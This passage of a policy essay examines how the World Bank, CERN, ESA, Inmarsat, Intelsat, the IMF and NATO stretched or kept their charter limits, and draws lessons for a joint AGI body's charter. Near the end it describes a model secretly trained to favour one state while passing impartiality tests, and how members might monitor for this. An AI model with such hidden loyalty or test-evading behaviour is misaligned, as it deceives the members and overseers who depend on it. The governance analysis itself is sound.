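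### Why the founders wanted it

Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury drafted the clause in 1943 to cover decisions on loans. The 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which founded the Bank, extended it to all decisions and otherwise accepted it without debate. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, had added the requirement of impartiality. He said in 1946 that the Bank and the International Monetary Fund had to "win the full confidence of the suspicious world".

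A legal memorandum in the World Bank Group Archives' *PRDDR* (1991), a folder of internal papers, quotes a US Treasury briefing from February 1944 on whether the Bank could avoid political lending. The Treasury expected several safeguards to help. The Bank would finance only specific projects that technical experts had examined, and would mostly guarantee private loans, whose lenders would care about repayment. An advisory council of outsiders would guide its general policy, and no country would have more than 25% of the votes. The Treasury still conceded that no rules could keep politics out completely, and that much would depend on the people in charge.

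Several of these safeguards soon weakened or disappeared. Guarantees never became the Bank's main business, and by 1990 the advisory council had not met for forty years. From 1980 the Bank also lent to support changes in government policy, and economics was much harder to separate from politics in these loans than in loans for projects such as dams.

### Portugal and South Africa

In the mid-1960s the UN General Assembly asked the Bank to stop helping Portugal, because of its African colonies, and South Africa, because of apartheid. A majority of the Bank's executive directors, who represent the members and approve loans, voted to keep lending to both countries. In 1966 the Bank approved $10 million for Portugal and $20 million for South Africa, according to International Viewpoint's *Early conflicts between the UN and the World Bank IMF tandem*.

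*The World Bank and Human Rights* (Shihata, 1988) describes the legal dispute that followed. The Bank argued that section 10 prevented it from complying. The UN's legal counsel replied that the clause protected a member's internal politics, not international conduct that broke its basic obligations under the UN Charter. The Bank rejected this, but its lawyers conceded in 1967 that, although the Bank could not treat a member's political character "as an independent criterion for decision", it had to consider the economic effects of that character and of UN condemnation.

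The Bank then stopped lending to both countries anyway, for reasons it described as economic. It said that South Africa had become too rich to qualify, and that Portugal had large reserves, could borrow elsewhere and lacked good development policies. These reasons may well have been genuine, but the General Assembly got much of what it had asked for, and an outsider could not tell how much politics had influenced the Bank's decisions.

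The same difficulty arose when the United States openly brought politics into decisions on loans. In 1977 Congress instructed the American executive director to oppose loans to governments that grossly violated human rights, unless the loans served people's basic needs. The Bank's lawyers held that section 10 applied to the directors too, but that nobody could challenge a vote for being politically motivated. In a 1987 opinion, Ibrahim Shihata, the Bank's general counsel from 1983 to 1998, added that the chairman could rule a political debate with no clear economic relevance out of order. A director could still vote for political reasons without mentioning them.

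### Shihata's opinion on governance

In the 1980s, loans for policy reform made up about 18% of lending by the Bank's main arm and 12% of lending by its arm for the poorest countries. Some of these loans required governments to cut the civil service, reorganize ministries or sell state companies. In a 1989 study of sub-Saharan Africa, Bank staff traced the region's economic problems to a "crisis of governance" and called for independent courts, a free press and respect for human rights.

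Some staff wanted the Bank to take up governance directly, while others thought its credibility depended on staying out of politics. Directors and senior managers had started to raise the subject too. Shihata wanted to settle the legal limits before the debate went further, so he wrote an opinion for the executive directors, who have the power to interpret the charter. A version from 30 November 1990 is in the World Bank Group Archives, and the final one is dated 21 December.

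Shihata allowed the Bank to consider political events only if they had "direct and obvious economic effects relevant to its work". Staff had to show the effect clearly in each case, and a minor effect was not enough. He also defined governance narrowly, as "good order" in managing a country's resources. Good order meant rules that people know in advance, institutions that apply them, and independent courts or arbitrators to settle disputes.

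On that definition, the Bank could support reform of the civil service and the legal system, public auditing and budget discipline, and could make some of these reforms loan conditions. But it could not prefer a republic to a kingdom, favour a party, try to change a borrower's foreign policy or carry political messages for donors. It also could not require borrowers in general to become Western-style democracies. Shihata warned that the Bank would risk acting ultra vires if it took on political reform without amending its charter. He contrasted the Bank with the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, whose charter, agreed by its founders that May, committed it to multiparty democracy and human rights.

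The World Bank's tribute *Ibrahim F I Shihata* credits the framework in his opinions with getting the Bank actively involved in legal and judicial reform. A staff note in the same archive folder, scheduled for senior managers on 17 December 1990, ruled out overt political choices such as promoting multiparty democracy. But it suggested that greater openness about public spending might take the Bank into "hitherto closed issues, for example military expenditure".

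In June 1995 several executive directors objected that Bank documents increasingly contained political judgments about borrowers, and they asked Shihata where the boundary was. He recounts this in an opinion later republished as *Prohibition of Political Activities in the Bank's Work* (2003). He answered that the charter normally prevented the Bank from promoting political rights. Alston's report to the UN, *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2015), notes that Shihata left room for an exception if violations were so pervasive that they had significant economic effects.

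### Corruption becomes an economic subject

James Wolfensohn became the Bank's president in 1995. Human Rights Watch (2013) quotes him as later recalling that, within days of his arrival, the general counsel told him in great secrecy not to mention "the 'C' word", meaning corruption. The general counsel was still Shihata, whose 1990 opinion had allowed the Bank to help reform a civil service in order to reduce corruption. If Wolfensohn remembered correctly, the Bank could work to reduce corruption as long as it did not call it that.

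Wolfensohn ended that reticence in October 1996, when he spoke of the "cancer of corruption" at the Bank's annual meeting. He presented it as an economic problem that moved money from the poor to the rich, raised the cost of doing business and deterred investors. In September 1997 the executive directors approved a strategy to fight corruption. The Bank would protect its own projects from fraud, help governments that asked, and take corruption into account when deciding how much to lend and for what.

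Action against corruption is one of the easier cases to defend under section 10. Another clause of the charter requires the Bank to make sure that borrowers use loans for the stated purpose, with attention to "economy and efficiency", which it can hardly do if it ignores theft. But corruption is also a political subject, because an accusation from the Bank can damage a government and help its opponents.

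### Human rights and criminal justice

Wolfensohn had also set up a task force on human rights, but the Bank did not adopt its report. In January 2006 the general counsel, Roberto Dañino, circulated a legal opinion on his last day in office. According to ESCR-Net's *World Bank, When Will It Be Human Rights First, Articles of Agreement*, he concluded that the charter may "permit, and in some cases require" the Bank to recognize the human rights side of its work. Alston explains that Dañino would have let the Bank consider any human right that had "economic impact or relevance". This test was much easier to meet than Shihata's requirement of "direct and obvious" effects, and it did not treat political rights as a special case.

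That October, Dañino's successor, Ana Palacio, described his opinion as "allowing, but not mandating" action on human rights, and said that human rights should not become a reason for more loan conditions. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank on human rights active support but no politics* (2006) reported a mixed reaction from campaigners, one of whom feared that the Bank would focus on states' duties and ignore its own. A later general counsel, Anne-Marie Leroy, pointed out in 2013 that the executive directors had never received or endorsed Dañino's opinion, so it was not Bank policy.

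Leroy was more permissive about the Bank's work on criminal justice. In February 2012 she concluded that the Bank could do such work if it had "an appropriate and objective economic rationale" and avoided political interference. She argued that crime discourages investment, destroys jobs and harms the poor most. She read the ban on politics as covering mainly party politics and ideological disputes, and proposed ways to manage the remaining risk, such as staying out of individual cases. In October, when two UN experts suggested that the Bank's lending should support states' human rights obligations, she and a colleague replied that the Bank could consider only "direct and obvious" economic effects.

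Alston calls this a double standard, and the two tests do look different. He shows that the reasoning in the criminal justice opinion would apply almost as well to human rights, because violations also harm economies and affect the poor most. The Bank had also found economic reasons to work on money laundering and terrorist financing. In his account, human rights was one of the very few subjects the Bank still treated as mainly political, along with support for the military and intelligence services.

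### The freeze on lending to Uganda

In 2023 Uganda adopted a law that punishes homosexual acts with life imprisonment and, in some cases, death. That August the World Bank (2023) said the law "fundamentally contradicts" its values. It said it would not present any new public financing for Uganda to its executive directors until it had tested extra measures to protect sexual and gender minorities in its projects. The Ugandan government called the decision unjust and hypocritical, according to *World Bank halts new Uganda loans over anti-LGBTQ+ law*.

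In its statement, the Bank gave no estimate of the law's effect on Uganda's economy. It said that ending poverty required including everyone, and that its environmental and social standards required more protection. Those standards are a good reason to change how the Bank runs a clinic or a school, because people who fear arrest may stay away. They are a weaker reason to freeze all new public lending, and an appeal to the Bank's values is not an economic consideration in any ordinary sense. Shihata would probably have asked for evidence of economic harm first.

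The Bank resumed lending in June 2025, as Reuters' *World Bank to resume Uganda funding after halt over anti-LGBT law* (2025) reported. The law was still in force, but a spokesperson called the protective measures satisfactory, according to myGwork's *World Bank resumes lending to Uganda* (2025). The Bank had prepared new projects in social protection, education and help for refugees. Because the Bank based its decision on its projects, it did not have to say whether Uganda's law had become acceptable.

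### Faithful reading or empty ban

Shihata's defenders can argue that he interpreted the charter faithfully. The charter tells the Bank to consider economics, and economists had learned that investment often fails where courts, budgets and civil services do not work. A bank that ignored this would waste its members' money. His opinion also set prohibitions, which he defended against colleagues who wanted to go further.

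The opposing view is that a ban on politics means little if it exempts political decisions with economic effects, because most have some. Alston wants the Bank to do more about human rights, but his comparison also helps those who want it to do less. If the same reasoning could admit both criminal justice and human rights, and the Bank accepts only one, its choice probably depends on something other than the charter's wording.

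The first view is convincing for the opinion of 1990, with its narrow definition and demanding test, but less so for what came later. The test was never part of the charter, so a later general counsel could replace it with a looser one. The results of such a test also depend on the state of research. Shihata noted in 1990 that economies had grown quickly under many political systems, which supported his refusal to let the Bank demand democracy. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run. That estimate might be enough to make democracy the Bank's business under Dañino's test, but probably not under Shihata's, because the effect is neither direct nor obvious.

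Members could have changed the clause openly, but an amendment needs the support of three-fifths of them, with 85% of the votes. In *The Lawful Scope of Human Rights Criteria in World Bank Credit Decisions*, Ciorciari (2000) points out that most members are developing countries, which would probably oppose a wider political mandate. They had enough votes to block an amendment, but a new legal opinion did not require amending the clause.

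The clause still limited what the Bank could do. Leroy's 2012 opinion, much like Shihata's in 1990, barred the Bank from favouring parties or candidates and from endorsing a form of government. The Bank has not made democracy a general condition of its loans. As of 2015 it also had no comprehensive human rights policy, but Alston blamed this mainly on the Bank's outdated and inconsistent reading of the clause. He thought the clause allowed such a policy.

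### Drafting an exception

The prohibitions that lasted longest describe conduct that people can recognize, such as supporting a candidate. The rule that only economic considerations are relevant gave way more easily, because the Bank could satisfy it by finding an economic reason. A charter for a joint AGI body would therefore do better to forbid the body to use its models to influence an election than to require it to consider only safety. If a party in a member country promised to leave the project and build a rival model, its victory would plainly affect safety, so a board required to consider only safety could justify trying to influence the election. A ban on influencing elections would apply whatever the board's reason.

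A joint AGI body's ban will need some exceptions, since a ban with none might stop the body from responding to a real emergency. The Bank's own staff and lawyers judged when its exception for economic effects applied, and that exception grew. The Bank also has to respect binding decisions of the UN Security Council, such as embargoes, even when they are political. That exception depends on a vote outside the Bank, and in the 1960s the Bank refused to extend it to the General Assembly's recommendations on Portugal and South Africa. The Bank's experience suggests putting the test for an exception in the AGI body's charter and having someone outside the body decide whether it is met.

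An outside decision-maker would have to act quickly in an emergency and could misuse the exception for its own political ends. But the board of a joint AGI body would at least have to persuade someone who did not work for it and had no stake in its proposed project.

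## Peaceful-use clauses in joint technology organizations

States have also founded organizations to build technology together, and several of their charters forbid or restrict military use. A joint AGI body would need clauses more like these than like the World Bank's ban on politics. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has kept to its ban since the 1950s. The European Space Agency (ESA) and Inmarsat, which ran communications satellites for ships, both came to serve armed forces without any change to their clauses. Intelsat banned military use of only some of its services, and armed forces used the others.

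### CERN

Twelve states signed CERN's charter, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, in 1953. Article II limits the organization to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

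CERN has given up little by keeping this ban, because its physicists collide particles to find out what matter is made of, and their results have had little direct use in weapons. Some early plans for a European laboratory included a nuclear reactor, but governments preferred to keep reactors, which had obvious military and commercial value, under national control.

CERN's duty to publish its results makes its ban on military work easier to uphold. Weapons work usually needs secrecy, and visiting physicists would notice a project whose results never appeared. Armies have little reason to press for special access, since they can read the published results. CERN also runs no service that an army might need in a crisis, so its member states have never had to refuse an army access to one. But the ban covers only CERN's own work, and armies now use the World Wide Web, which CERN staff invented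 and CERN gave away in 1993.

A joint AGI body could copy CERN's wording, but its circumstances would be different. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) predicts that AGI will have more important military applications than communications satellites had, let alone particle physics. The body also could not publish everything, especially its model weights.

### Two readings of "peaceful"

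Space organizations usually promise to be "peaceful", but lawyers disagree about whether that means non-military or only non-aggressive. The first reading bars an army from using a peaceful satellite even for routine telephone calls, while the second allows any use short of aggression.

Gantt (2003), in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses" in the Exploration and Use*, sets out the case for the second reading, which the United States has long supported. The UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence, and a state can hardly defend itself without preparing its forces in advance. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 applies the Charter to space, so peaceful use must allow for defence. The treaty reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, but in orbits around the Earth it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

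Supporters of the first reading can cite the same treaty, which reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes and immediately afterwards forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there. Even a purely defensive base would break that rule, which suggests that the drafters meant something stricter than non-aggression, at least for the Moon. The Antarctic Treaty (1959) is clearer, because it reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and then expressly prohibits "any measures of a military nature".

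The partners in the International Space Station could not agree on what "peaceful" meant when they negotiated their agreement in 1988. According to Gantt, they settled this by letting each partner decide whether the use of its own modules was peaceful. The project could then go ahead, but each government became the judge of its own conduct.

### The European Space Agency

ESA's 1975 convention commits its members to cooperate in space "for exclusively peaceful purposes". For most of its first 50 years, the agency disavowed any connection with defence (Breaking Defense, *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative*, 2025). In practice the separation was less strict, since ESA helped the European Union build Galileo, a navigation system with an encrypted signal that armed forces may use.

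In June 2025 ESA's council cleared the way for an optional programme that would use space for "resilience and security purposes" (ESA, 2025). Ministers approved the programme, European Resilience from Space, in Bremen that November. Breaking Defense reports funding of €1.35 billion over three years, about 6% of ESA's record budget. The programme will first fund a system that gives governments frequent, detailed satellite images, with support from new navigation services and secure communications.

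ESA (2025), in its account of the Bremen meeting, described the mandate to use space for "non-aggressive defence purposes" as a historic change. Members made it without amending the convention. The agency publicly justifies the change by relying on the word "non-aggressive" and by asserting, in *CM25 Elevating the future of Europe*, that it can support European security "in line with its Convention".

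The reading is respectable, since American officials had defended it for decades. A satellite image of tanks gathering near a border clearly helps a country defend itself, but it could also help an army choose targets for an invasion, so whether the use is aggressive depends on what the customer does with the image. UNITED24 Media's *Europe enters new era of space militarization* (2025) called the programme "explicitly designed for military use", whereas ESA describes it as dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications.

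The political circumstances had changed far more than the law. Breaking Defense attributes the shift to fear of Russia and doubts about whether Europe could still rely on the United States for military space services. Optional funding also made a dispute less likely, because neutral members such as Austria, Ireland and Switzerland could decline to pay for the programme. France and the Soviet Union had no such option when the UN billed them for peacekeeping.

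### Inmarsat

Inmarsat began work in 1979, mainly to give ships reliable communications, including for distress calls. Under Article 3(3) of its convention, it "shall act exclusively for peaceful purposes". It was also a business, in which telecommunications operators chosen by the member states financed the satellites, competed with one another to sell the service, and voted according to their investment. In *Recent Developments at Inmarsat*, Auckenthaler (1995), then its general counsel, put private ownership at roughly 60%.

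Auckenthaler describes how Inmarsat changed its reading of the clause. At first, a ship involved in an armed conflict could use the system only for distress and safety calls and other humanitarian purposes. By 1995, Inmarsat also allowed peacekeeping and "peace-making" forces to use it, even while fighting, if they were acting under the auspices of the UN Security Council.

The Gulf War of 1991 had shown how much armed forces wanted such services. *Military and Civilian Satellites in Support of Allied Forces* (Smith, 1991) called it the first large American military action that could draw on a large array of satellites. American satellite circuits filled up, and the allies leased capacity on a Soviet satellite, according to a magazine report cited in Reuters' *Gulf Allies Forced to Use Soviet Satellite*. Coalition navies also used Inmarsat. Under the older reading, ships in the conflict should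 have made only humanitarian and safety calls. The later reading would probably have allowed them to use Inmarsat for the war itself, because the Security Council had authorized the coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. But the Council did not command the coalition, so even that depends on interpreting "under the auspices" broadly.

The new reading has some merit because it made the exception depend on a vote outside Inmarsat, so neither the staff nor the investors could declare a war peaceful by themselves. But it also turned a promise to act exclusively for peaceful purposes into permission to support combat, and Inmarsat did not amend its charter first.

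Amending the Inmarsat convention would have been slow. Two-thirds of the member states had to ratify any change, and the operators from those states had to hold two-thirds of the investment. Auckenthaler reports that an amendment to serve aircraft took four years to ratify, while one to serve vehicles on land was still awaiting ratification after more than six. Inmarsat's members had also grown used to reading the convention flexibly. In December 1994 they decided that it allowed the organization to create an affiliated company, although Auckenthaler concedes that the founders can hardly have intended to grant that power.

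Requiring Security Council backing did little to limit later military use. Military customers used the network for logistics and video links around the time of the 2003 Iraq war, according to eWeek's *Comm in the High-Tech War*. The Council had not expressly authorized that invasion. Inmarsat was a private company by then, but its revised convention still required the company to act exclusively for peaceful purposes. Inmarsat Government, the company's arm for government customers, has since announced its choice of terminals for a $578 million US Navy deal.

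### Intelsat

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's proposal, had a narrower ban on military use. Its permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, barred the use of "specialized" services, such as navigation and weather observation, for "military purposes". The ban did not cover public telecommunications, such as telephone calls, data and television.

Gantt reports that the public service carried military communications. Government and private traffic travelled over the same channels, so in practice nobody could tell them apart. Each member's domestic law determined what its national operator could send, so a government did not need the other members' agreement to use the satellites for its own army.

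Gantt infers from this use that Intelsat's members accepted non-aggressive military communications. The text supports him, because drafters who excluded military purposes from one service could easily have excluded them from the other. His similar but more cautious argument about Inmarsat is less convincing. Inmarsat's clause covered everything the organization did, and navies' use of the system does not show that the other members thought it was permitted. Those members may have stayed silent because they agreed, or because they did not want a quarrel with the US Navy.

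Intelsat's ban was also easy to accept because armed forces could get specialized services elsewhere. Forethought notes that they set up their own satellite systems.

### Why some bans held

| Organization | Precision of the ban | Value of the banned use | Ability to see what users do | Who interpreted the words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CERN | High, because it names a kind of work | Low | High, because CERN does the work and publishes it | CERN and its members, with little to dispute |
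| ESA | Low | High, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Partial, because governments decide how to use the images | Member governments |
| Inmarsat | Low | High for navies and for sales | Partial, because a terminal's owner is easier to identify than the purpose of a call | Staff and member governments |
| Intelsat | Fairly high, but only for specialized services | Limited, because ordinary channels and military satellites were available | Very low for ordinary traffic | Each user's government, for ordinary traffic |

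How much members would gain from the forbidden use seems to matter more than how precisely the charter forbids it, particularly when the members who interpret the ban are also the customers who would benefit from relaxing it. Precise wording helped CERN, but if CERN had run a satellite network, its members might well have argued that an army's payroll data was not a "military requirement". ESA kept to a vague clause for decades while most of its members saw little need for it to do defence work.

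How easily a ban can be relaxed also depends on whom it protects. Most ESA members had armed forces that could use better images, and the states with most to fear from those images were outside the organization. Few voting members therefore had reason to oppose relaxing the ban. A ban that protects some members from others should be harder to relax, because the members at risk can oppose the change from within.

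### Offensive cyber operations

A ban on "offensive" cyber operations would soon raise the same kind of dispute as "peaceful". A government that broke into a foreign server to stop an attack would call that defensive, and it might be right. The charter should instead forbid anyone to use the body's models to enter or disrupt a computer without its owner's permission. The board itself would need a ban on remote intrusion, and this wording would extend that ban to member governments. It would also stop the police from using the models to take over a criminal gang's server, so the founders might want an exception for operations that an independent court has approved.

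The pressure on this ban would be severe. The founders' intelligence agencies would value a system that could break into almost any network. Intelsat's members could meet their military needs elsewhere, but members of a joint AGI body would have accepted limits on building powerful models outside it. If the body refused to help, they might have no comparable system. Most of the countries whose networks they wanted to enter would be non-members with no vote.

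The body could see more than Intelsat did if everyone used the models on the body's own computers. It could record every request and look for attempts to break in. But defenders and attackers both start by searching software for weaknesses. A member could request such a search, claiming it wanted to repair its own systems, and then use the results to attack someone else from computers the body could not monitor.

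### Domestic repression

The word "repression" would be even harder to apply, because most governments would describe their own repression as policing or counter-terrorism. The charter could instead name specific acts, such as using the models to identify people at a peaceful protest, rank citizens by their political opinions or trace a journalist's sources. An outside judge could recognize violations of these bans, as with a ban on supporting an election candidate. A stricter charter could bar the body from supplying police and intelligence services at all, but that would also deny them help finding kidnappers or stopping bombings.

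Monitoring would be difficult because repression consists largely of ordinary office tasks. An official might ask a model to translate messages, compare photographs and summarize a file, and each request could just as easily be part of a murder investigation. Security services would also insist on keeping their requests secret, even from the body's staff.

If a member spied on its own citizens, those citizens would have no vote on the board. Other members might object, but they would lose little from the spying and would hesitate to start a dispute that could expose their own police to inspection. The easiest compromise would be to let each member's law decide what its agencies may do, as Intelsat did with ordinary traffic. That would protect people tolerably well in a country with strong courts, but offer almost no protection in one without them. The founders could instead let individuals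 complain to an outside tribunal, but people under secret surveillance seldom know about it.

### Loyalty to one state

MacAskill's draft would let members forbid systems loyal to one state. Such a system would favor that state when its interests conflicted with those of other members. For instance, it might give that state's officials better advice or leave a weakness in software it wrote for other members. A ban would therefore apply to how the body builds its models as well as to how people use them.

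This ban has an advantage over the peaceful-use clauses because a breach would harm every member except the one it favoured, so the others would have a strong reason to oppose a looser reading. But the favoured state would have an equally strong reason to cheat, since secret control over everyone's most capable AI would be worth more than any satellite contract, and the country hosting the laboratory would have the best opportunity to do so.

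The charter would need to define disloyalty carefully, because a model that follows the law of the country where it runs, or helps a member's government with its budget, is not disloyal to the other members. The charter could prohibit training a model to give any state a hidden advantage over another member. Detecting a breach would be harder than defining one, because a model could behave impartially in every test and favour one state only in a rare situation that the testers had not thought of.

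Unlike CERN's members, the members of a joint AGI body could not rely on publication to reveal forbidden work, but the body could still be open to them. The charter could entitle each member to place engineers in the laboratory, with access to the training data and a record of every change to the model. Developers could also write the charter's ban into the model's instructions, but members would still need their engineers there to check that nobody had secretly changed those instructions.

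## The IMF after 1971 and NATO after 1991

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and NATO, the Western military alliance, each lost their defining job and then grew, whereas ESA and Inmarsat took on military work while continuing their original jobs. The IMF had supervised fixed exchange rates, which governments gave up in the early 1970s. NATO had defended Western Europe against the Soviet Union, which broke up in December 1991, a few months after the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact dissolved. The IMF's members eventually amended its charter to fit its new role, but NATO's members left their treaty's statement of purpose unchanged.

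### The end of fixed exchange rates

The IMF's original charter, the Articles of Agreement, required each member to declare a fixed price for its currency in gold or US dollars, called its par value. The IMF's *Article IV of the Fund's Articles of Agreement* (2006) explains that a member who wanted to change its par value beyond a set limit had to persuade the Fund that the change would correct a "fundamental disequilibrium". A member that made such a change without the Fund's agreement could no longer borrow from it, as happened to France from 1948 until 1954.

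The system depended on an American promise to sell gold to other governments at $35 an ounce. President Richard Nixon suspended that promise on 15 August 1971 (Ghosh, *From the History Books*, 2021). In December the main economies agreed on new exchange rates, and the Fund's executive board adopted a decision on practices that members "may wish to follow" until effective par values resumed (reprinted by the World Gold Council). The decision let currencies move up to 2.25% either side of their new rates, although the Articles allowed only 1%.

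Par values never resumed. Britain let the pound float within six months, and Chatham House's *Policymakers can learn from Nixon's 'dollar shock'* (2021) dates the final collapse to early 1973, when the yen and the main European currencies floated too. For the next five years, most of the Fund's largest members were breaking a central rule of its charter. The Fund could have refused to lend to them, but a penalty that had worked against France alone was useless when nearly everyone had broken the rule and nobody knew how to restore it. *IMF History 1972-78, Volumes 1, 2 and 3* (de Vries, 2016) reports that the Fund instead started new activities and increased its lending.

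### Amending the Articles afterwards

The Fund's board of governors approved the Second Amendment on 30 April 1976 and sent it to the 128 members. Edwards noted at the time, in *The Currency Exchange Rate Provisions of the Proposed Amended Articles of Agreement*, that in many countries the legislature had to consent. The amendment took effect on 1 April 1978, after three-fifths of the members, with four-fifths of the votes, had accepted it. It then also bound the members that had not accepted it.

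The amendment made floating legal. Members may now choose any exchange arrangement except a link to gold, and need only notify the Fund. In return, the Fund must exercise "firm surveillance" over their exchange rate policies, which in practice means regular consultations and reports. Members also accepted obligations on domestic economic policy for the first time, because problems such as high inflation can disrupt exchange rates. Crockett and Heller concluded that the Fund's responsibilities had become much broader.

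The Fund's authority had also weakened. It had lost its power to object to a devaluation, though it had gained a right to comment on a government's budget. Members must "avoid manipulating" exchange rates for an unfair advantage, but at home they need only "endeavor" and "seek" to follow sound policies.

A small group of members, led by France and the United States, had negotiated the new text outside the executive board. Several directors and staff members complained that its terms were vague, but they could change little because the compromise was delicate. A director from one of the countries that wrote it replied that the terms would become precise with use. Legislatures voting on the amendment therefore had to approve powers whose extent the Fund would work out later.

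*The Fund's Mandate* (2010), a paper by the IMF's lawyers, explains that the Fund's listed purposes have hardly changed since 1945, but that decisions by its executive board have updated what the mandate means in practice. At the time, the Fund could not use its annual review of a country to discuss domestic policies that harmed other countries unless the harm passed through that country's own balance of payments, the record of its transactions with the rest of the world. According to the paper, the board could remove this restriction itself, but only a charter amendment could oblige a country with a stable economy to change its policies for the benefit of others.

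In 2012 the board adopted a decision that requires the Fund to look for such spillovers every year, according to the Atlantic Council's *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice*. No amendment followed, so a stable country can still ignore the Fund's advice, and the Atlantic Council thinks the larger members have not heeded it enough. The Fund's staff can now discuss almost any economic policy with members, but the Articles still limit what the Fund can require of them.

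### More conditions on loans

The Articles require the Fund to lend "under adequate safeguards", and it has long attached conditions to its loans so that borrowers fix the problem that made them borrow. For about four decades, these conditions were mostly targets for budgets, credit and exchange rates. The Fund might tell a government to reduce its deficit, but the government chose which taxes to raise or which spending to cut.

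From the mid-1980s the Fund added structural conditions, which specify the reform itself, such as selling a state company or rewriting a labour law. *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014* (Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King, 2016) counts 55,465 conditions of all kinds in 4,590 loan documents across 131 countries. The average number of structural conditions rose from very low levels to a peak of about 16 per country per year in 1998–99. For all conditions, the median country with a programme had about 42 a year between 1996 and 2007, while Russia in 1998 and Ukraine in 1999 had more than 140 each. A later version of the dataset, which starts in 1980, contains 58,406 conditions, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *New IMF conditionality database launched* (2017). The five extra years added fewer than 3,000 conditions, which fits the view that earlier loans came with far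 fewer.

These counts are only a rough measure of interference, because the sale of a national telephone company and a minor reporting rule each count as one condition. The range of subjects the conditions cover is more relevant to the Fund's mandate. In the mid- and late 1990s, 70–80% of programmes included at least one condition on state-owned companies. In 2014, 63% of programmes included an institutional reform, a category that covers legal systems, business regulation, the environment and social protection.

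After heavy criticism of its role in the Asian financial crisis, the Fund promised in the early 2000s to demand less of borrowers. Researchers disagree about whether it did. Kentikelenis and his colleagues found that the average number of structural conditions in 2014, 12.1, was the same as in 2001–07. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2018) found that the average fell by a third between 2003–07 and 2010–17, and that the remaining conditions were closer to the Fund's core expertise. Part of the difference may arise because the first finding uses a single year and the second an eight-year average. Even on the Evaluation Office's more favourable figures, the Fund did not return to the narrow conditions of the early 1980s.

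The causes are also disputed. The IMF attributes the growth to its work in low-income and formerly communist countries, where many structural problems can hold back an economy at once. Kentikelenis and colleagues trace its start to pressure from the United States, which wanted loans to promote market reforms. The Fund's staff may also have contributed, since each department has a reason to add conditions on its own subject and none bears the full consequences of an overloaded programme. But the executive board approved the loans, so the members with most of the votes could have stopped the trend.

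The borrowers also consented, though often because they had no other source of funds. They make up a large share of the Fund's members but hold a small share of its votes, so the growth of lending conditions looks well approved when measured by votes but much less so when measured by number of countries.

### An American charge of mission creep

In a speech in April 2025, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the Fund of mission creep. He said it devoted "disproportionate time and resources" to climate change, gender and social issues (Axios, *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank*, 2025), which in his view crowded out its work on the wider economy (Fitzgerald, *Reforms needed at IMF and World Bank, US Treasury Secretary says*, 2025). The Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, could have argued that the Articles allowed this work, since a hurricane can ruin a small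 country's finances. She did say that countries facing extreme weather needed the Fund's support. But the day after the speech she also promised to take up the American concerns, because the Fund was a membership organization and would do what its members wanted (Business Recorder, *IMF will incorporate US concerns in its policies, Georgieva says*).

GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* reports that the Fund then merged its climate and gender units into a broader department, dropped some subjects from its work programme, and made Bessent's former chief of staff its second-in-command. By April 2026 Bessent was calling the two sides "very aligned". But in October he criticized the Fund's Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which lends for long-term risks such as climate change, for straying into development lending, according to IANS's *US urges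 stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*.

Bessent's description is more accurate about the subjects than about how the Fund took them up. The executive board approved the trust and a strategy on gender in 2022, when an earlier American government supported both, so staff did not add these subjects without the members' approval. American policy later changed, and the United States holds about 16% of the votes, enough to block major decisions, which need 85%. It also wanted the institutions to do more in some areas. *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Bessent asked the Fund to examine unfair trade and currency practices more closely, which is near the centre of its mandate, and asked the World Bank to finance critical minerals.

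The Fund narrowed its work without any formal ruling on what the Articles allow. GZERO Media reports that other members felt pressure to avoid discussing climate. A dominant member can evidently narrow an organization's work as informally as members can expand it, and it is just as hard to tell whether the other members approve.

### NATO's new operations

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 does not name the Soviet Union. In Article 5, the members agree to treat an armed attack on any of them in Europe or North America as an attack on them all. The preamble adds a broader aim of preserving peace and security. The Soviet collapse therefore removed NATO's main enemy without making any clause obsolete.

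NATO's leaders set out its tasks in documents called strategic concepts. The November 1991 concept mentioned crisis management mostly as something the members still had to develop an approach to, and confirmed that the alliance's scope and the members' rights and obligations were unchanged. NATO soon went further and used force where no member had been attacked. It bombed Bosnian Serb forces in 1995 and then sent about 60,000 troops to keep the peace in Bosnia. In March 1999 it began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo without authorization from the UN Security Council.

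NATO's leaders approved a new strategic concept in Washington on 23 and 24 April 1999, while the alliance was bombing Yugoslavia. It provided for "non-Article 5 crisis response operations", meaning military operations that do not require an attack on a member. Its list of risks included sabotage, organized crime and the movement of refugees. The leaders left out the 1991 assurance that the alliance's scope was unchanged, though they declared that its "purpose and nature" were the same. In 2003 NATO took command of an international force in Afghanistan. NATO members have since signed protocols to admit new countries but have never amended the treaty's purpose.

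### The German judgment of 2001

The parliamentary group of the PDS, a left-wing German party, argued that the 1999 concept had changed the treaty so much that it needed the Bundestag's consent. The government had discussed the concept with the Bundestag but had not asked it to approve an amendment. In November 2001, the Federal Constitutional Court (2001) ruled for the government.

The judges first considered whether the leaders had meant to amend the treaty. The concept had no ratification clause, and most of it was analysis and general intentions. The judges then said its content would still amount to an amendment if it clearly contradicted the treaty or clearly went beyond it. They conceded that crisis operations were an important expansion of NATO's tasks that the treaty had not implied. But they saw the change as a "further development" of the treaty's open wording, partly because members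 had no duty to join such operations and would decide case by case.

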